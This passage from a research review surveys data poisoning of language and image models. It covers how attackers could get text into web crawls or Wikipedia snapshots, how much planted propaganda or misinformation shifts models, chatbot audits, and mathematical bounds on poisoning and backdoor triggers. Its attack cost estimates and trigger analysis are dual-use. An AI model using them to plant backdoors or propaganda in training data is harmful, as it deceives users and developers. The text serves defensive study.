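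If 6.5% of malicious edits reached a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into it, and Wikipedia would probably block them long before that. A patient attacker with a narrower aim might need far fewer. Carlini and colleagues proposed saving the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. By their estimate, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. They report that they notified Wikipedia, but they don't say whether it adopted either change.

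### Comments that reach the training data

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues examined whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments on other people's websites.

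They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training text. The planted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

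$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.13\%$$

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that was enough for a backdoor in earlier experiments. If exactly 0.13% of attempts succeeded, the attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post only about 6,300 comments, since about 4% of planted comments survive.

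This is probably too optimistic for the attacker. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments contained about 420,000 tokens in total, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, each. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might have to post more than 200,000 comments for 8,400 to survive. In a separate count, at most 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account.

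Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while a backdoor's random characters survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting therefore defends much better against crude backdoors than against propaganda, which reads like ordinary text.

### How much the models changed

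Graf and colleagues measured the effect of such text by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model new questions and checked which of two answers it assigned a higher probability. The answers were identical except that the company names were swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison shifted this preference, compared with a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests, used no poisoned data.

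| Parameters | Stage | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | Pretrained | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million | Instruction-tuned | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | Pretrained | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 |
| 709 million | Instruction-tuned | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | Pretrained | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion | Instruction-tuned | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

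Before instruction tuning, the lowest poison rate affected the larger models much more. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more poisoned tokens at the same rate. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both saw roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At ten times those rates, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The number of poisoned tokens explains these results better than the rate does, even though the planted preference had no trigger. This is probably because ordinary web text seldom compares the two companies, so adding more of it does little to weaken the preference.

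After instruction tuning, larger models kept less of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept about a fifth of it. The remaining shifts are so small that chance may explain part of them. In the 709-million-parameter model, for instance, the lowest poison rate left a bigger effect than the highest. Planted text without question-and-answer labels is harder to filter out, but the largest model kept none of the shift it caused.

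The effect may persist in leading models, which are at least hundreds of times larger. It stopped declining between the two largest sizes in the table, and Graf and colleagues used one tuning recipe, whereas commercial developers use much longer and more varied ones. Leading models train on trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion, a poisoning rate of 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, or about two million surviving comments. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned comments rather than their share of the data, an attacker would need far fewer, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

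### False medical advice

False medical claims could injure people, whereas a small preference for Boeing is fairly harmless. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added articles containing medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training collection. The main result, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines led to 4.8% more harmful content. The 2,000 poisoned articles cost $5 to generate.

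The headline on Tangermann's article says that this compromises "the whole thing", which is too strong for an increase of 4.8%. The $5 also covers only writing the articles, not getting them onto websites, into a crawl and past the filters, because the researchers put them straight into the dataset.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the hospital system whose researchers led the study, describes a check that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It would be less useful if it also flagged many correct answers.

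### Tay and the Pravda network

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of the public corrupting a deployed system. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the program. But users produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests.

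The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is a more deliberate effort. According to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence AI models rather than human readers. A model might learn from these articles in training, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. Developers can block a website from search results immediately, but removing what a model has learned is much harder.

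Evidence about training is limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To see what models learn from such pages, the lab gave a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of known articles to continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether models learn from those. The model also reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so a page's presence in the archive is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce it.

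There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on such text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Governments produce this material mainly for human readers, so it need not be an attack on AI. The experiment added the documents after pretraining, which may have made them more influential than the same text scattered through the original data.

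### What chatbots find by searching

Audits of chatbots' answers have produced very different figures, mostly because they use different questions. NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) criticised the report for not publishing all its questions and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. In that paper's own test of 416 answers, 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited the network. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about stories that reliable outlets had not covered. A chatbot that searches for such a story may find only propaganda, even if its training data contain none.

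The largest recent audit supports the lower figure. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, also found that chatbots mostly debunked false claims, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

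Results are much worse on topics that only propaganda sites cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested such topics. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%. Blocking 191 sites removed them almost entirely from Claude's search results, but about as many answers still agreed with the claims. This comparison used only 34 pairs of answers, so it could have missed a modest benefit from blocking. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes an audit by the think tank Demos with intermediate results. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52% refuted them.

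Some of these answers may also reflect training, since an audit of finished chatbots cannot easily separate the effects of training from those of search. Testing the same model with search turned off would help.

### Looking for attacks that nobody has found

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found a single match in one dataset, a reseller that answered every request with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M.

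Their search covered one kind of attack on two public datasets. Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot search most of it. *Large language models and misinformation*, a piece from The Lancet, raises this problem for medical models. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for searching the data because it can easily miss a backdoor.

How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on its chance of finding a real attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a dataset contains deliberate poison. If a search would detect 90% of such attacks and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would detect only 10%, the chance falls to

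$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8}\approx 18\%$$

For commercial training data, the second case is probably closer to the truth.

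## Mathematical accounts of resistance to poisoning and its limits

Ordinary training minimises an average loss, and a single extreme value can move an average arbitrarily far. Early theoretical results on data poisoning therefore seem to allow much more damage than most experiments show, and researchers have since tried to explain the difference.

### One example against a hundred

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that one poisoned example can give a linear regression model any weights the attacker chooses. The smallest case has a single weight $w$ and predicts $y$ as $wx$. Suppose 100 honest examples all have $x=1$ and $y=2$, so that honest training gives $w=2$, and the attacker wants $w=-5$. Under the squared loss, each example contributes a slope of $(wx-y)x$. At $w=-5$, the honest slopes add up to

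$$100\times(-5-2)\times 1=-700$$

Gradient descent stops where the slopes sum to zero, so the attacker needs one example with a slope of +700. The example $x=700$, $y=-3501$ has exactly that:

$$(-5\times 700+3501)\times 700=700$$

Adding honest data does not help, because the attacker can use a bigger outlier. Hoang makes the same claim for logistic regression, but the example in that part of the proof lacks the required slope.

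A learner could discard such an outlier, but poison can also look ordinary. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for this reason, it can do some harm even against the best learner. In their model of malicious noise, each training example comes from an attacker with probability $\beta$, and the attacker chooses both the input and the label.

Suppose a spam filter can already classify all mail except messages from one sender, who writes a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest mail. The attacker copies that sender's messages and gives them the opposite label. The two labels become equally common when

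$$(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon=\beta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At that point no learner can tell which label is correct, and it may misclassify all of the sender's mail. The fraction $\beta/(1-\beta)$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. With three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 3% on every problem.

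This limit describes the best possible learner on the problem hardest for it, so it predicts little about a particular network. At the same ratio, the attacks that Lu and colleagues compared lowered networks' accuracy by 1.11 to 13.73 points. The damage can exceed 3% because ordinary training is far from the best defence. It can be smaller if the data contain no 3% that is easy to confuse, or if the attack fails to find it.

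### More parameters, more directions to push

Hoang's main theorem concerns models that already have a defence against outliers. One such defence shortens every example's slope to a maximum length before averaging. Another replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the slopes. With $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples, the theorem shows that attackers can still make a linear model with $D$ parameters settle on any weights they like if

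$$D\ge 169\left(\frac{H}{P}\right)^2$$

With 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, that is 1.69 million parameters.

When the number of dimensions $D$ is large, random directions are almost at right angles, so each honest example pulls the weights mostly in its own direction. If every pull has length 1, the average of the $H$ honest pulls has length at most about $12/\sqrt{D}$. The $P$ poisoned examples can all pull the same way, with a combined strength of up to $P$, so they can balance the honest examples once $P$ reaches $12H/\sqrt{D}$. This gives $D\ge 144(H/P)^2$. Allowing for chance raises 144 to 169.

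The theorem also requires $H\ge 6272\,D\ln D$, which for 1.69 million parameters means about 150 billion honest examples, and so 1.5 billion poisoned ones. A dataset with 10,000 honest examples and 100 poisoned ones has the right ratio but is far too small for the theorem to apply. The theorem shows that training would stay at the attacker's weights once it reached them, but not that it would reach them from an ordinary start.

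Real networks differ from this worst case in several ways. The proof assumes that honest inputs vary equally in every direction, but photographs vary mostly in a few, so their pulls on the weights reinforce each other much more. The proof also lets the attacker choose any input, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. Hoang expects the result to hold even with a fixed range, because it depends more on the direction of the poison's pull than on its size. Finally, an attacker can calculate which poison will hold a linear model's weights in place, but would have to predict the result of a long training run to do the same to a deep network.

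### How hard the clean data pull back

The Gradient Canceling attack needs poison whose average gradient cancels the gradient from the clean data. Lu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of bad weights, no poison can do this below a certain poisoning rate.

The proof is short for logistic regression with two classes. Let $t$ be the model's score for an example, with its sign set so that $t$ is positive when the model is right. The example then has the loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$. If all the weights grow by the same small proportion, this loss changes at the rate

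$$\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}$$

A negative value means that the example pushes the weights to grow. This push is weak when $t$ is near zero, because growth hardly changes the score, and when $t$ is large, because the model is already confident. The push is strongest, at 0.278, when the score is about 1.28.

Now suppose the attacker wants weights that the clean data pull to shrink, with an average strength of $c$. If there are $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples for each clean one, they can pull back with a strength of at most $0.278\,\varepsilon$. The attacker therefore needs

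$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{c}{0.278}$$

For $c=0.05$, this threshold is about 18% poison relative to the clean data. The squared loss has no such threshold because an example's pull keeps growing with its error, as the outlier at $x=700$ illustrates. Hoang's claim about a single poisoner must be false for logistic regression, because there each example's pull is limited.

However, the threshold applies to one exact set of weights, and a classifier's answers depend only on the signs of its scores. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the threshold without changing any answers. Suppose a classifier has one weight and every clean example has a signed input of 1, so any positive weight gets them all right. With 3% poison, an attacker can make training settle at a weight of about −0.017, which gets every clean example wrong, but only if the poisoned inputs are about 77 times as large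 as the clean ones. If they have to stay within the clean range, training settles at a weight of at least 3.5 and the classifier still gets every clean example right.

In this example, limiting the size of inputs protects accuracy more than the loss function does. That fits the MNIST experiments, in which restricting poisoned images to the normal range of values cut the damage by more than a third.

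For neural networks, the threshold is only a necessary condition, so an attack may fail even above it. It is also a poor guide to how much damage a smaller attack can do. Lu and colleagues' target weights for ResNet-18 would take 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones to reach, by the estimate they found most useful, and the proven minimum is about a quarter of that. Yet three per 100 caused 63% of the intended damage.

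### Damage near a smooth optimum

Halder and colleagues offer a different reason why a little poison might do little harm. Trained parameters sit near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is almost zero, so a small shift in them raises the loss very little.

With one parameter $\theta$, measured from the clean optimum, the clean loss near the bottom is about $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. Let $q$ be the slope of the poison's loss at that point and $\varepsilon$ the poison rate. For small $\varepsilon$, training settles where $h\theta+\varepsilon q=0$, so the parameter moves by $-\varepsilon q/h$ and the clean loss rises by

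$$\frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon q}{h}\right)^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2q^2}{2h}$$

The damage grows with the square of the poison rate. If $h=1$ and $q=5$, the loss rises by 0.125 when the poison rate is 10% but only 0.00125 when it is 1%. Halder and colleagues prove the same rule for any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth, training reaches the clean optimum, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it.

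Language models did not follow this rule in the group's own experiments, where the exponent was usually not 2 and changed during training. One reason is that training stops early or the training text differs slightly from the test text. The loss then still has a slope at the final parameters, so a shift in them proportional to $\varepsilon$ adds damage proportional to $\varepsilon$.

A further reason is that some directions are nearly flat. Where $h$ is tiny, the same poison moves the parameters a long way, and the term $q^2/2h$ becomes huge. Halder and colleagues suppose that a large network has many such directions and that longer training reaches flatter ones. As the training time $T$ grows, the clean error that remains falls like $T^{-\beta}$, while the poison's influence grows like $T^{\gamma}$. If training stops at about the point where the two effects balance, the damage follows

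$$\Delta\propto\varepsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

For example, $\beta=3\gamma$ gives an exponent of 1.5. If there are hardly any nearly flat directions, $\beta$ becomes very large and the exponent returns to 2.

The researchers found signs of the required curvature in a model with 168 million parameters. Their theory also matches how the measured exponents changed with model size and training time, but they developed it to explain those changes and had to assume that training stopped near the balancing point. They call the link to language models a modelling hypothesis. Even if that hypothesis is right, the squared rule applies to a fixed kind of poison, and an attacker can look for poison that pushes the model along the flattest directions.

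### Well-separated classes

Some datasets are much harder to poison than others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with the best available methods, using three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones (*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*). The table gives their results for a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The second-to-last column divides separation by the spread of scores within a class, and the last column divides it by the range of scores a poisoned example can have.

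| Task | Error without poison | Added error, points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email, spam or not | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A dataset on which a classifier makes few errors can still be vulnerable to poisoning. With the 3% of Enron emails closest to the classifier's boundary removed, the error was only 0.2% without poison, but poison still added 33.1 percentage points.

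A simple inequality helps explain the pattern. The poisoned model has the lowest possible total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total cannot exceed what the clean model would get on the same mixture. The clean model has a small loss on clean data, and its loss on each poisoned example is at most some value $M$, which depends on how extreme poisoned inputs can be. Since the loss in question is never smaller than the error rate,

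$$\text{error after poisoning}\le\text{clean loss}+\varepsilon M$$

With a clean loss of 0.02, $M=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, no attack can raise the error above 20%. Well-separated classes make the clean loss small, and a narrow range of inputs makes $M$ small. Suya and colleagues also work out the best possible attack exactly, but only for inputs that consist of a single number.

This could partly explain why deep networks hold up, because their later layers tend to separate the classes well. The group tested the idea by training linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using the internal features of networks at different stages of training. In better networks, the two classes were further apart and poison did less harm, with a correlation of −0.98 between separation and added error. However, those features came from clean training. When a whole network is trained on poisoned data, the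 poison also affects the features it learns.

### Gradient descent and the width of a network

Training takes many small steps, so a bad example can move the parameters only so far. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose training takes one step for each of $n$ examples, and tampering adds an error of length $s_i$ to step $i$. For problems whose loss has a single valley, the extra loss is at most about

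$$\frac{a}{\sqrt n}+\frac{b}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

for constants $a$ and $b$. The first term is there even without poison, because the data are limited. If the total tampering is no more than about $\sqrt n$, the second term shrinks just as fast, and poison costs little extra. For 60,000 examples $\sqrt n$ is about 245, and for 6 million it is about 2,450. The tolerable amount of tampering therefore grows with the dataset while its share of the data falls from 0.4% to 0.04%. The paper also proves that no training method that sees only these slopes can do better by more than a constant factor.

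The guarantee extends to two-layer networks if the classes are separable in a suitable sense. It covers an attacker who changes either a few examples a lot or every example very slightly. In both cases, the network must be wide enough to learn the task but not too wide.

Experiments also suggest an upper limit on width, so the limit may not be just an artefact of the proof. Wang, Mianjy and Arora trained networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose steadily with width on clean data, but on poisoned data it rose, levelled off and then fell. This agrees with Hoang's view that extra parameters help poisoners, though it does not prove that very wide networks must fail. Bubeck and Sellke's law favours larger models, since a smooth fit requires more parameters, but it concerns changes to test inputs rather than to training data.

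### Memorising bad labels without wider harm

A large network can also learn a wrong label exactly and still get similar inputs right. The extreme case is a classifier that gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random, it memorises all the wrong labels, but each one affects only the inputs nearest to it, so about 1% of the answers change. A linear classifier uses the same weights for every input, so every wrong label has some effect on every answer. Deep networks fall somewhere between these two classifiers.

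Halder and colleagues studied a model where the damage from poisoning can be calculated. Each example involves only one of many features. If there are few clean examples per feature, a poisoned example ruins its own feature but doesn't affect the others, so the total damage is proportional to the poison rate $\varepsilon$. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the poison affects each one only slightly, and the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Most inputs are unharmed when clean examples are scarce, but at low poison rates the average damage is smaller when every feature has plenty of them.

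Poison that is easy to tell apart from clean data may do the least general harm. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with a backdoor in 5% of the images. The network's accuracy on clean images rose with the strength of the trigger used in training. The paper proves a version of this result for linear models. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, so they stop changing the weights that clean images need.

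Memorising wrong labels can still do harm that clean accuracy does not measure. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, it left a network vulnerable to tiny changes in its inputs.

### Spare capacity and backdoors

The ability to fit poisoned data separately from clean data also makes backdoors possible. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a simple example in which one corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every clean picture. A linear classifier multiplies that pixel by a weight, but the product is zero for every clean picture, so clean pictures don't constrain the weight. If an attacker adds pictures with a white corner pixel and the wrong label, the classifier can fit them by giving that pixel a large weight, without changing its answers on clean pictures.

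Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a model can label arbitrarily without making any errors on real data. If the capacity is zero, a backdoor of this kind is impossible. When a linear model has far more dimensions than the data use, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker does not have to search for an unused direction.

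Their theory also gives a number of poisoned examples that is always enough. If the attack may fail on a share $\eta$ of triggered inputs, and the proof may fail with probability $\delta$, the number is of order

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a type of model can fit. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, so the poison can become a vanishing share of the training set. This agrees with the finding that 250 documents were enough for language models trained on very different amounts of text.

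The agreement is only partial, because $V$ grows with model size. Under the formula, a model with 13 billion parameters could need far more poison than one with 600 million, but 250 documents were enough for both. The formula gives a sufficient number, and the true requirement may be much smaller, so the two are consistent, but the theory does not explain why the requirement stayed the same. It also assumes that the learner fits every training example perfectly. Manoj and Blum show that a linear learner can detect the poison if it must classify every example by a wide margin and the trigger is smaller than that margin.

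### The lethal dose conjecture

How much poison could the best possible defence withstand? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose an answer for each test input separately. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learner can usually get that input right. The conjecture is that, with $N$ training examples, no defence can tolerate more than the order of

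$$\frac{N}{n}$$

insertions and deletions. If an attacker changes that many, a random sample of $n$ examples will contain about one poisoned example on average, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

The conjecture is true in several simple cases. In one, there are $m$ possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. It needs about $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen a given input. In a dataset of size $N$, that input appears about $N/m$ times, so the attacker has to change only about $N/m$ examples. A related argument covers any two possible tasks that differ in a share $d$ of their examples. The learner needs at least on the order of $1/d$ examples to tell the tasks apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about $dN$ examples.

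A learner could approach this limit with a defence called Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "cat". Each poisoned example enters only one group and can change at most one vote, so fewer than 20 of them cannot change the answer. Groups of size $n$ allow $N/n$ votes, so the defence is stronger when the models can learn from fewer examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi chose better ways to vary the training images, which doubled the amount of poison the defence provably withstands on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without losing accuracy.

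However, small groups make weaker models. When Lu and colleagues split the MNIST training data into 1,200 groups, the clean accuracy of their small image network fell from 99.13% to 95.53%, but the damage from 0.8% poison also fell, from 2.77 points to 1.66.

The conjecture gives an upper limit on the poisoning that the best defence can withstand, and ordinary training may fail with far less. For a fixed kind of input, this limit rises in proportion to $N$, yet extra clean text did not protect language models from 250 poisoned documents. The value of $n$ is also usually unknown, and Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture can be too pessimistic when attackers can only add examples. However, its prediction that difficult inputs are easier to poison fits the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which attacks succeeded more often on the planes that networks classified least reliably.

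### How strong a trigger must be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how conspicuous a trigger has to be. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to them and changes their labels. They compare a linear model on fixed features with a model that also has one squared feature in the trigger's direction.

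In the linear model, the poison creates a weight on the trigger proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A test input with the trigger multiplies that weight by $\alpha$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. With the squared feature, the weight is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ and the input contributes another $\alpha^2$, which makes the effect proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. If $s$ is the spread of clean data in the trigger's direction, the strength needed for a given success rate is

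$$\alpha=s\left(\frac{c_1}{\pi}\right)^{1/2}\ \text{(fixed features)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha=s\left(\frac{c_2}{\pi}\right)^{1/4}\ \text{(learned feature)}$$

for constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. An attacker with 100 times less poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong against fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a learned one. On artificial data with the same averages and spread as MNIST's 3s and 8s, at a poison rate of 1% and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. In both cases clean accuracy hardly changed.

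Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism behind the constant number of poisoned documents in the language model experiments, but their result is about poison rates. They assume unlimited data and never derive a constant count. Their own experiments use poison rates of 1% to 36% within a class. In the language model experiments, the poison rate fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest. By the formula for a learned feature, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times stronger for the largest model, but the same trigger kept working.

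The spread $s$ may explain the difference. In this model clean inputs vary in the trigger's direction, so they provide evidence that the direction does not predict the label. As $s$ approaches zero, so does the strength the attacker needs, at any poison rate. That is Manoj and Blum's corner pixel again, and a string that never occurs in ordinary text is probably closer to that case. (Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are cheaper where the data vary a lot, but their formula implies the opposite.)

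Flynn and colleagues also find that triggers work best in the direction where clean data vary least, and they confirmed this with ResNet-18. They add a complication for the attacker, who may be free to use any trigger in training but only a small sticker in the real world. With the trigger at test time held fixed, the model's reliance on it follows roughly

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

for positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$. It rises with the strength of the training trigger, reaches a peak and then falls, because a small weight is enough to fit examples with a very strong trigger.

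### Do clean data contradict only some poison?

The simplest idea that could connect these results is that clean examples counteract poison only when they provide evidence about the same inputs. Let $P$ be the number of poisoned examples and $r$ the number of clean examples that are relevant to the attack. If every example counts as one vote, the poison's share of the vote is

$$\frac{P}{P+r}$$

For ordinary inputs, $r$ grows with the dataset, so the outcome depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If a trigger never appears in clean data, $r$ stays at zero and the outcome depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

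Several findings fit this idea well. For example, random wrong labels were harmless, and backdoors depended on the count of poisoned examples, while a planted attitude with no trigger depended on the rate. The experiment on rival companies is a better test because it also had no trigger, but $r$ was small. The count again explained the results better than the rate did. The idea also explains why training directly against a planted behaviour weakened it much faster than training on unrelated clean text did.

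Optimised poison does not fit an account in which training examples act like votes. Adding three poisoned images per 100 clean ones seriously damaged performance on ordinary images, where the clean examples should have easily outweighed the poison. The account could weight each example by how strongly it changes the parameters, but then clean data would protect overall accuracy only until someone found poison with a strong enough effect.

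Backdoors also faded during training on clean text without the trigger, which should not have happened if such text were irrelevant to them. The likely reason is that a trigger in a language model, unlike the corner pixel, does not have a weight to itself. The network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so learning one thing disturbs another.

The idea doesn't explain why a rare trigger would ever work less well than a common one. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments with agents, a rare string worked far less often than a kind of text that can appear in ordinary requests. The two tests also differed in other ways. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, so the agent had to apply the behaviour more widely.

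The dilution experiments require a change to the idea. In them, clean number lists without the name Michael strengthened the backdoor for that name by ruling out a broader rule. Clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on which other rules would fit the poisoned data. The idea also does not explain why larger models often learned planted behaviours more easily from the same data.

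The idea also risks being circular, since almost any result would fit if researchers decided afterwards which clean examples were relevant. A fair test would set $r$ in advance. Researchers could insert the trigger, followed by normal text, into 0, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 ordinary documents and measure how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They would repeat this with different amounts of other clean text. If the idea is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of harmless uses of the trigger and hardly change with the amount of other clean text.
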